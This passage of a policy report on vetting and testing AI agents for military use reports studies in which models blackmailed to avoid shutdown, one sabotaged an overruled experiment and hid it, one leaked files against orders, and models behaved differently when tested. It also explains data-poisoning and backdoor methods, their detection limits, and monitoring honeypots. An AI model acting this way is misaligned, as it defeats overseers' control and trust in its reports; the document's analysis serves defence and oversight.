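A background check relies on a person's life history, but an AI agent has test results instead, and it may behave differently when someone changes its instructions, its tools or the version of the underlying model. Even a change of name can affect its behavior, which investigators don't have to consider when vetting a person. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI with an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name.

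Punishment is also a poor deterrent for AI agents, which have no career, family or freedom to lose. Operators can shut an agent down or retrain it, but nobody has shown that this prospect makes agents behave better, and in some experiments it made them behave worse.

Colleagues can't keep track of an agent that reads thousands of files in an hour. A second agent could monitor the first, but if both run on the same model, they may share the same flaw. A thousand copies of one model could all be disloyal in the same hidden way, which is unlikely among a thousand clerks an army hired separately.

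Agents have some advantages over people. An adversary can't recruit them with money or threats to family, software can record their every action, and testers can expose them to the same temptation many times before they start work. Researchers have used such repeated tests to study how agents behave as potential insiders.

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent acting on its own motives against its operators' instructions. The researchers placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces where a harmful act would serve the agent's goal or prevent its shutdown. Some models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and in other scenarios models took simulated actions involving corporate espionage and murder.

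The researchers deliberately used an artificial set-up that put the harmful option within the agent's reach, so the results don't show how often an agent in a real headquarters would do something similar. Kutasov and colleagues later traced most of the problem to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had hardly covered agents with tools. They believe that Claude, faced with an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go. This explanation is less alarming than a hidden grudge, but it is still some cause for concern in a military setting, since a real crisis can also read like the opening of a dramatic story.

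Training has since greatly reduced the behaviour. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations cut the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test.

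Kutasov and colleagues warn that a perfect score on a known test is weaker evidence than it looks. After training on scenarios built like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. A security service would have the same problem vetting an applicant who had rehearsed the interview answers.

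Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, a project lead at an AI laboratory overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros. It reported that the run had finished without errors and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Over 20 runs, it interfered without permission in 19 and hid the interference in 11. Of the 11 other models, one hid something in a single run and the rest never did, although all 11 sometimes openly blocked or changed the work.

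These figures are not a ranking, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's output in 12 of the 20 runs also included a remark that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently in real work. But the agent carried out the sabotage with permissions it already had, without a stolen password or an internet connection, so an isolated network would not have stopped it.

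In another of their simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment from his investors. In one run, it passed facts from his files to a lawyer, and it warned the investors after he had told it to stop taking actions. Human officials also sometimes leak for reasons of conscience, and the law holds them responsible for the decision. If an AI agent concluded, rightly or wrongly, that a commander was hiding something similar, it could disclose classified files without any particular person having decided to do so.

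OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures during evaluations of their models in July 2026. Lawrence wrote in October about several recent incidents in which AI had evaded human oversight.

If vetting can't establish that an agent is trustworthy, an organisation can still limit the harm the agent could do. It can give the agent access only to the files its task requires, and have a person or an unrelated model review its work. It can also keep testing the agent after deployment, for example with a honeypot, which is a staged temptation such as a file of fake passwords that the agent has no reason to open. Counterintelligence officers use similar traps on people, though an agent may be better than a person at recognising one. Section 224 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 allows the secretary to set up new AI institutes, and Apollo Research suggests that these could build prototype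 honeypots for military settings.

### Suppliers, poisoned data and backdoors

Supplier screening extends vetting to companies. Officials ask who owns a supplier, where it makes its products and whether a hostile government could force it to cooperate. For some AI, Congress has imposed a ban instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that Section 1532 prohibits the department from buying or using AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran more generally. The secretary can waive the ban case by case, for instance for research or counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

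The ban is useful because a hostile government can order a company under its control to alter a product, and can obtain questions sent to servers in its country. But the ban excludes models based on who makes them, and an attacker can tamper with a model without owning the company that makes it.

An attacker who poisons a model's training data often wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A poisoned summariser might work normally for a year, then leave one brigade out of its summaries whenever a report contains a certain unusual phrase. Ordinary tests would miss this unless a tester happened to use the phrase. Malware scanners would miss it too because, as Microsoft points out, they look for malicious code, and a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

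The poison can come from almost anyone, because companies train models on text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. The paper also gives evidence against the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models impractical to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

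Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and to write normally otherwise, when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and 20 times more clean text gave no protection. A company that trains on more of the web is therefore no safer, and it gives attackers more places to plant their text.

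Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and training one to quietly leave out a brigade might take more examples. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the extensive further training that companies give a model before releasing it. In one of their smaller experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Their result shows that poisoning may take little effort, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model in military use.

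A buyer who tests each batch of data before adding it to the rest can still miss poisoned data, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found. The researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users or for nobody in particular. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

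Clean data made the poison stronger, and Clarke and colleagues suggest a reason. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so training has no basis for telling them apart and mostly links the German habit to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model of theirs expresses this as

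L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where L is the share of the habit that appears when a user mentions the name, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness to the measured 72% is no proof of the explanation.

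The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. Qwen3-8B learned from examples of an AI gaming the criteria used to grade its work, each paired with a particular instruction. After training on those examples alone, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction. The rate was 15.7% when those examples made up only a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean.

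Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that clean data made little difference, probably because their poisoned documents displayed the bad behaviour openly and were strong enough to work by themselves, while the number lists were too weak to do so. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and a small image classifier, and they did not test poison in a model's original training. In the German experiment, unrelated clean data had no effect. Still, inspectors might train a test model on a contractor's data set and find nothing wrong, and the backdoor could then appear when the department adds its own clean examples of the same task. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the finished model as well as each delivery.

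Some methods for examining finished models work fairly well. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for strings that have the typical effects of a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It is less dependable when the response varies, as a slanted summary would. It also needs the model's files, so a department that rents access to a commercial model would have to ask the company to share them or to run the scan.

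For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods. The most successful method tried a long list of candidate words to see which of them changed the model's behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates, and a real defender couldn't count on that. More sophisticated searches never found the trigger. Some of the backdoors had no trigger word and instead made a model write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. A military equivalent might be a model that plays down one country's activities. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that is unusually easy to talk out of its safety rules deserves suspicion.

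Investigators may not need the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to a model's trigger without ever setting it off, which would at least narrow an investigator's search. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple classifiers that used a deliberately backdoored model's internal activity to detect, almost perfectly, when it was about to misbehave. They might not work as well on a backdoor that a hostile intelligence service had designed to evade them.

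A ban on named foreign products removes some suppliers with an obvious motive to tamper, but officials still have to test whatever they buy from the others. An American company trains on the same public web as everyone else, buys data from contractors and employs people whom a foreign service might recruit. It may also start from an open model that someone else trained. Any of these could let someone tamper with its model, whatever the company's nationality. Blacklisting a domestic supplier, as the department did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, also leaves the remaining suppliers' models to be tested. Section 1533 of the same act orders a cross-functional team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, and that framework could include such tests.

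### Theft of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its maker's permission. They can strip out its safety training and practise attacks on it in private until they find wording that reliably fools the version in military use. If the department had trained the model on classified documents, the thief could also question it about them. An army can make a stolen code book useless by changing its codes, but if it replaced a stolen model, the thief would still have whatever the old one had learned.

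Existing procedures suit the risk of someone copying a model's weights better than they suit most of the other risks, because the weights are a set of files and an organisation can control access to files. It can encrypt them in storage, keep few copies, record every access and require two people to approve any transfer. It can also limit the speed of the server's connection so that large files take a long time to copy. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one megabit per second, which is plenty for sending text answers to a modest number of analysts, would take about three months. Monitoring software could detect the transfer during that time. An insider with physical access and a portable drive could copy the files much faster, so guards and searches matter too.

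A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to answer a question. Some processors can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, which reduces the number of people who could copy them, but the protection then depends on the chip's design. The company that trained the model also has copies on its servers, outside the military's control, and a thief will target whichever site has the weakest protection.

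The security framework under Section 1513 would set requirements for the AI that the department buys, and Section 6601 tells the director of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such guidance may well keep thieves out, but following it won't show whether the model was sound to begin with. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can prove that the weights on a military server are identical to the ones the company shipped. The fingerprint will still match if someone poisoned the data used to train the model.

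## Testing a system before it is fielded

A matching fingerprint shows the department that it received the model it ordered, but testing is still needed to find out what the model does. Military testers try a system in conditions close to those it will meet, and use the results to predict how it will behave in the field. This is fairly safe for a rifle, which will work much the same next year as it did in testing, but for an AI agent the prediction depends on assumptions that are often false.

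### Tests, hazards and the decision to field

Developmental testing checks whether a system's parts meet their specifications while engineers are still building it. A test team could give the hypothetical summariser several hundred reports for which experts had already written summaries, and count what it left out. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It classes AI that follows rules written by people as ordinary software. Models that learn from data are harder to test, because a small change in the input can alter the output unpredictably, and developers change configurations so fast that results for one version may not hold for the next. The guidebook recommends involving testers earlier, writing testable requirements, and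 using formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a program will not break a stated rule.

Operational testing checks whether the intended users can carry out a mission with the complete system in realistic conditions. For the summariser, working analysts would use it under a deadline, with some garbled or deceptive reports included. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers judge whether an AI system is effective, suitable for its users and able to survive an attack. Their attacks must include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model.

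The manual also requires two sets of test data. Developers and testers share the first, but only the testers have access to the second, which must include situations new to the model and have no examples in common with the first set or the training data. A model that has merely memorised examples it has already seen should do badly on the second set. Testers need to see the training data to check for overlap, and the manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting them access. A company that trained a frontier model on much of the public web may well refuse, and then the testers can't be sure that their examples are new to the model.

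As issued in December 2024, however, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, and the guidebook leaves most of that subject to future releases. A language model bought through the normal acquisition process is still subject to testing under the parent rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). But the summariser's testers would have no procedures written for generative AI.

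The Pentagon's rules for testing weapons may change soon. Its operational test office, DOT&E, whose staff the department cut in 2025, plans to overhaul its policy, guidance and manuals, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had urged the department to involve testers sooner, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the department intended to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. These reforms concern weapons in general, so the department could adopt them without adding anything on language models.

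Testers also have to know which failures to look for. In a safety analysis, engineers list hazards (conditions that could lead to harm) and rate each by how severe and how probable the harm is. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School did this for AI that advises crews on air and missile defence, in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021). They divided an engagement into sensing the threat, communicating, engaging it and assessing whether the shot worked, and looked for possible failures at each stage. In one scenario, a ship's AI has learned from faulty data, and they traced how this could let a hostile attack through and how it could lead the ship to attack someone who isn't hostile. In another, the crew distrusts the AI's advice.

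A list of hazards includes only those someone has thought of, and each must be assigned a probability. Engineers have decades of failure records for valves and fuses, but very few for AI that advises a crew, so the probabilities are often guesses until testing provides better estimates.

An authority outside the test organisation normally decides whether to field a system, weighing the test results against operational need, cost and schedule. An assurance case is meant to show this authority how much weight the results deserve. It consists of a claim that the system is acceptable, the evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) limits the main claim to saying that, within a defined scope, the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk.

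For the summariser, the claim might be that at most one summary in 100 omits a source's warning that the information is doubtful. The evidence might be 300 test summaries without such an omission. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that the reports used in the test resemble those analysts will submit next year, and that the model will still behave the same way.

### What a clean record proves

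If the summariser's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 clean runs would happen only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees them can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. In general, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far below 1 in 100, but 300 clean runs can't show it. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need roughly 475 runs to support the same claim.

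To support a claim that a system fails only once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs without a failure. At one run a minute, continuous testing would take almost six years. Testers can shorten this for a summariser by spending more on computing and running many copies at once, but somebody still has to judge three million summaries. No navy will stage three million missile attacks on a ship to test its defences.

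Agents need to be even more reliable because each task has many steps. If a task has 50 independent steps, each step works 99% of the time and any failed step ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. Showing that for a single step would take about 15,000 trials without a failure.

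The 60% figure could be too high or too low. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it. Errors may also cluster in a few runs, leaving the rest clean. With 99% reliability at every step, the share of runs without any error could range from 50%, if no run had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same runs. Testers therefore learn more from running the whole task than from measuring its steps separately and multiplying the results, though each whole run takes longer.

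The rule of three also fails when runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 reports came from ten scenarios, with 30 versions of each. If the model handles either all versions of a scenario correctly or none, the extra versions add no information. The testers then have only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%. Real cases usually fall between this extreme and full independence. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With 30 runs per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 4%.

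Memory also makes test runs depend on one another, since what an agent stores in one run can affect the next. Testers can make the runs independent by erasing the agent's memory before each one, but then they are testing it without the months of memory it may have in the field.

Strictly speaking, the count of test runs has to start again whenever the system changes. If a supplier replaced the model every month and the testers could manage 300 runs a month, they could never show a failure rate below 1 in 100. They could carry over older results only if they had evidence that the new version behaves like the old one.

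These figures assume that each kind of situation arises about as often in the field as it did in the test. An enemy will look for a situation in which the system fails and then create it, for example by planting an instruction, and the 3/n bound does not limit how often that will work. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so a clean record may partly reflect a system behaving better because it was being tested.

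### The eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues examined how far published military tests depend on conditions like these. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices, including only those described in enough detail to show what testers examine, at which stage and against what standard. They also interviewed about a dozen people from operational testing, defence procurement, frontier AI evaluation and military AI policy. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each method relies on, keeping only those that the method's description stated or directly implied. The eight remaining assumptions form four clusters.

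| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, and a sample from each class represents the rest. | Two proposals to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected. |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance. | The agent chooses its own sources as it works. |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems stays fixed. | An ally's system joins the network after certification. |
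| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process. | Each step affects the next, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans. |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change. | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same. |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed. | The agent reorders its priorities, and it is unclear whether it has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander. |
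| Composability | Parts that work alone are a good guide to the whole. | Three agents each produce a sound plan, but the plans rely on different timetables. |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in when necessary. | Proposals arrive faster than an officer can judge them. |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the argument linking test results to behaviour in the field. A programme can make a sensible claim about its system and pass every required test, yet still have little reason to expect the system to behave the same way on operations.

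In one of the five command scenarios, an AI agent maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships, the shared map of which ships, aircraft and submarines are where. It combines data from surface radar, aircraft, acoustic sensors and allied reports. It also decides where the picture has gaps and which sources to query about them.

Suppose testers want to know whether bad weather makes the agent's picture less accurate, so they run the same exercise in calm seas and in a storm. The agent consults different sensors in the storm. If the picture gets worse, the testers can't tell whether the cause is the weather or the agent's choice of sources. They could limit the agent to a fixed list of sources, but then they would be testing it without its ability to choose sources, which is one of its main abilities. They also can't rely on the agent's own list of gaps, because it won't include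 the gaps the agent overlooks.

The next difficulty arises when the watch changes. The new officer inherits a picture in which the agent has not distinguished its earlier inferences from observations. The agent might have guessed on Monday that a faint contact was a fishing boat. By Wednesday, that guess could look as reliable as a radar sighting, and the agent may have stopped requesting sensor data on the contact. It now behaves differently from the agent that passed the test, but the software has the same version number, so current practice does not prompt a new test. The navy could freeze the agent's memory to keep it in its certified state, but the agent could then no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next, which is part of its job.

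The scenario is hypothetical. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, but inferred the problems from published descriptions of test methods and from the way agents work. They used public documents, so they may have missed solutions in classified programmes, and written rules tend to leave out what experienced testers do informally. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. It is still hard to see how an agent that chooses its sources and remembers its guesses could avoid the problems in the scenario. How much these problems matter in practice is uncertain, because a remembered guess might introduce an error into the picture as rarely as once a year or as often as once a watch.

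### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think testers can't currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for use in command". They propose ten narrower claims, which cover the first three clusters in the table. They leave supervision to later research because studying it requires experiments with human operators.

Three of the claims limit what the testers have to specify. The first is that the agent can be trusted in a particular role under stated conditions, such as tracking surface ships in a certain region with certain sensors. Developers of self-driving cars make similar claims about particular roads, speeds and weather. This approach is harder to use in war, because nobody can list the conditions in advance and the enemy will try to create ones the testers left out.

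Another claim is that evaluators can recognise a bad course of action even when the final answer looks right. The ships' agent might report a submarine's correct position after consulting a sensor it had no permission to use. Checking only the position would miss this, so evaluators need to grade each step, which is slow work for people. Language models can do some of it, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark on which no AI judge did well on every type of task. In another study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They therefore recommend AI judges more for exploring and sorting results than for certification.

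The claim about enforceable limits probably has the firmest basis. A separate program can check every action before the agent carries it out and block any that breaks a written rule. It could stop the agent from marking a contact as hostile without an officer's approval. Because the rule is short and precise, engineers can use formal methods to prove things about it that they could never prove about the model. But they have to be able to turn the rule into code, which is harder for a requirement like "keep the picture complete" than for the approval rule.

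The claims about stability concern change over time. Testers first have to run the same task many times from the same starting point to measure how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing is wrong. Without that baseline, they can't tell a real change from ordinary variation. They then have to trace the change to its cause, such as one remembered guess, and judge whether the agent has adapted sensibly or drifted from its task. Finally, a correction must reach everywhere the bad information has spread, soon enough to matter. If an officer corrects the entry for the fishing boat, any summary or plan that relied on it needs correcting too.

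For groups of agents, the remaining claims require tests of the whole group. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two supposedly safe models and got unsafe results 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment shows that separate certificates for two models are not evidence about the pair, but the 43% figure is not an estimate for a military system because the attacker chose the combination. Groups are also difficult to measure. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

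Testers could compare the agent at sea with a frozen copy of the version they certified by giving both the same sample of live data. If the two began to disagree, the memory of the agent at sea would be a likely cause. The disagreement would not show which was right, but the navy could use it to decide when to test again. Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to have an expiry date, and a named person or body to be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The authority would then have to keep renewing its decision to field the system.

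### Proposals for adapting the tests

Kapusta and colleagues, who work at the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, are more optimistic about existing practice. In their framework, a team starts by writing down what the system is for, what its users and commanders must be able to believe about it, and what evidence would justify each belief. The team then tests and improves the system until the responsible people accept that the evidence justifies those beliefs. After the system is fielded, the team monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

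The framework is meant to use the work that testing, safety and cybersecurity offices already do, and to show the gaps between their checks. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, penetration testers look for familiar flaws in a robot's software, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without anyone asking whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously. If the assurance case had to support a claim that the robot won't injure bystanders, someone would have to examine that risk. The framework might also save developers time, because they now often repeat tests or rewrite reports for different offices.

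Regular reassessment would help with the ships' agent because it happens even when the version number stays the same. A monthly test could reveal a change in the agent's behaviour, but a month may be too long if its memory can lead to errors within days. The framework does not specify how often to test, what level of risk is acceptable or how to assess that risk. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can use it.

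Other reformers want to change the scale the department uses to rate a technology's maturity. Technology readiness levels run from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in operation. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A prototype reaches level 7 when it is demonstrated in an operational environment, but an AI system can pass that demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data, such as images taken at dusk when it was trained on daylight images.

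Browne and Bailey would add five criteria for an AI system to meet before deployment. Its behaviour must match the commander's goals and the rules of engagement, and test results must justify confidence in it. It also needs suitable data, users who know its limits, and an organisation that can monitor it and shut it down. A system trained only on daylight images would score poorly on the data criterion for night operations, so its developers would know what to collect next. In an urgent case, leaders could still deploy a system that fell short on one criterion, but they would have to record the shortfall.

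A commander would learn more from this than from a single number. But Browne and Bailey designed the criteria for narrow AI with specific tasks, and they do not set pass marks. They suggest, for example, that a system might meet the criterion for goals if extensive testing found no violation of certain limits. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate as high as one in 100 uses, which may be tolerable for a system that schedules maintenance but not for a weapon.

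Testers could also get more evidence from the same budget. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends that test safety rules reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems. A crash that kills nobody is easier to accept, so testers could run more trials and more dangerous ones. CNAS also warns that good technical scores may not correspond directly to good performance in operations, so more trials won't help if they measure the wrong thing.

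None of these proposals settles how much a system's behaviour may change before it needs retesting. Richard and colleagues regard this as a main unresolved problem, and Kapusta and colleagues leave the threshold to each programme's plan. A programme that wants to keep its system in service has a reason to set a lenient one.

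## Human approval of weapons and targets

A programme may set its own threshold for retesting too low, but some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires three of them to approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before troops use it. Once the weapon is in service, the safeguard that officials mention most often is a person who approves each target. Software can strongly influence that person's decision without going through the directive's approval process, which applies to weapons rather than individual strikes.

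### Which weapons need senior review

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects their targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but naming a model of tank for the weapon to find doesn't count as selecting a target. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches a stretch of sea for any ship of a certain class is autonomous.

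Suppose a contractor offers the US Navy the patrolling missile. Officials first ask whether the directive applies at all. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that are unguided or steered by hand, and anything that isn't a weapon system. They then ask whether the missile fits one of four exemptions from senior review:

- weapons that only ever operate semi-autonomously
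- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by striking equipment such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some electronic attacks do

"Supervised" means that an operator can step in and end an engagement. The patrolling missile fits none of the exemptions. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and the Pentagon's AI office advises these officials.

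At the first review, the officials examine the missile's design and plans. They must verify that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask for instructions. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, testers must have tried the missile in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Operators must have clear controls for turning functions on and off, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the missile's surroundings, its data and the way people use it.

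A previous approval no longer covers the missile if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This is more specific than the rule for software authorisation, although officials still have to decide which changes are substantial. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The public can't tell how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review introduced in the directive's 2012 version. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Congress has since required an annual report on approvals and deployments, so its defence committees may know more.

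### Judgment without manual control

Under the directive, a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with care and within the law, but need not control it manually. A commander could satisfy that requirement by studying the shipping in an area, choosing a zone without civilian traffic, limiting a missile's patrol to two hours and launching it. The missile might then find and sink a ship with nobody watching. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement does not put a human "in the loop", the usual term for having a person select each target.

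The American government chose the word "appropriate" so that the level of human judgment could vary. A warship facing 30 missiles can't wait for an officer to approve each interception, and an enemy may jam the link to a distant drone. Manual control can also involve very little judgment. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has probably thought less about who might die than an officer who spends a day deciding where and when to release an autonomous weapon.

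The objection is that a standard this flexible is difficult to fail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the phrase has lacked a clear definition and describes a proposal to write more specific requirements into law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts how several states have pressed in international talks for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. American representatives have kept to the flexible wording. Adding "control" would matter most for weapons like the patrolling missile, whose commander makes every decision before launch.

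The Pentagon's public assurances go further than the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, cites an official who said in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement describes a practice, which the department could change without changing the directive. The same report covers an unpublished revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April, which describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. According to the doctrine, such systems need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any. The directive may also change, since a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

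### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol and conducts such reviews. The United States never ratified it but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even one that is exempt from senior review.

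Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They also ask whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. For the patrolling missile, the last question depends on whether it can distinguish a warship from a ferry at dusk or in heavy rain. The lawyers must rely on the testers for this, so any weakness in the tests also weakens the legal opinion. If a supplier later replaces the recognition model, the opinion rests on evidence about a model the missile no longer uses.

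A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully. The Tomahawk cruise missile can be aimed at a chosen building, so it easily satisfies the requirement that a weapon can be directed at a specific target. The law of targeting determines whether a commander may fire one at a particular building, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An Article 36 review happens long before anyone chooses that building, so it can't detect a mistake in a target list.

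### Software that proposes targets

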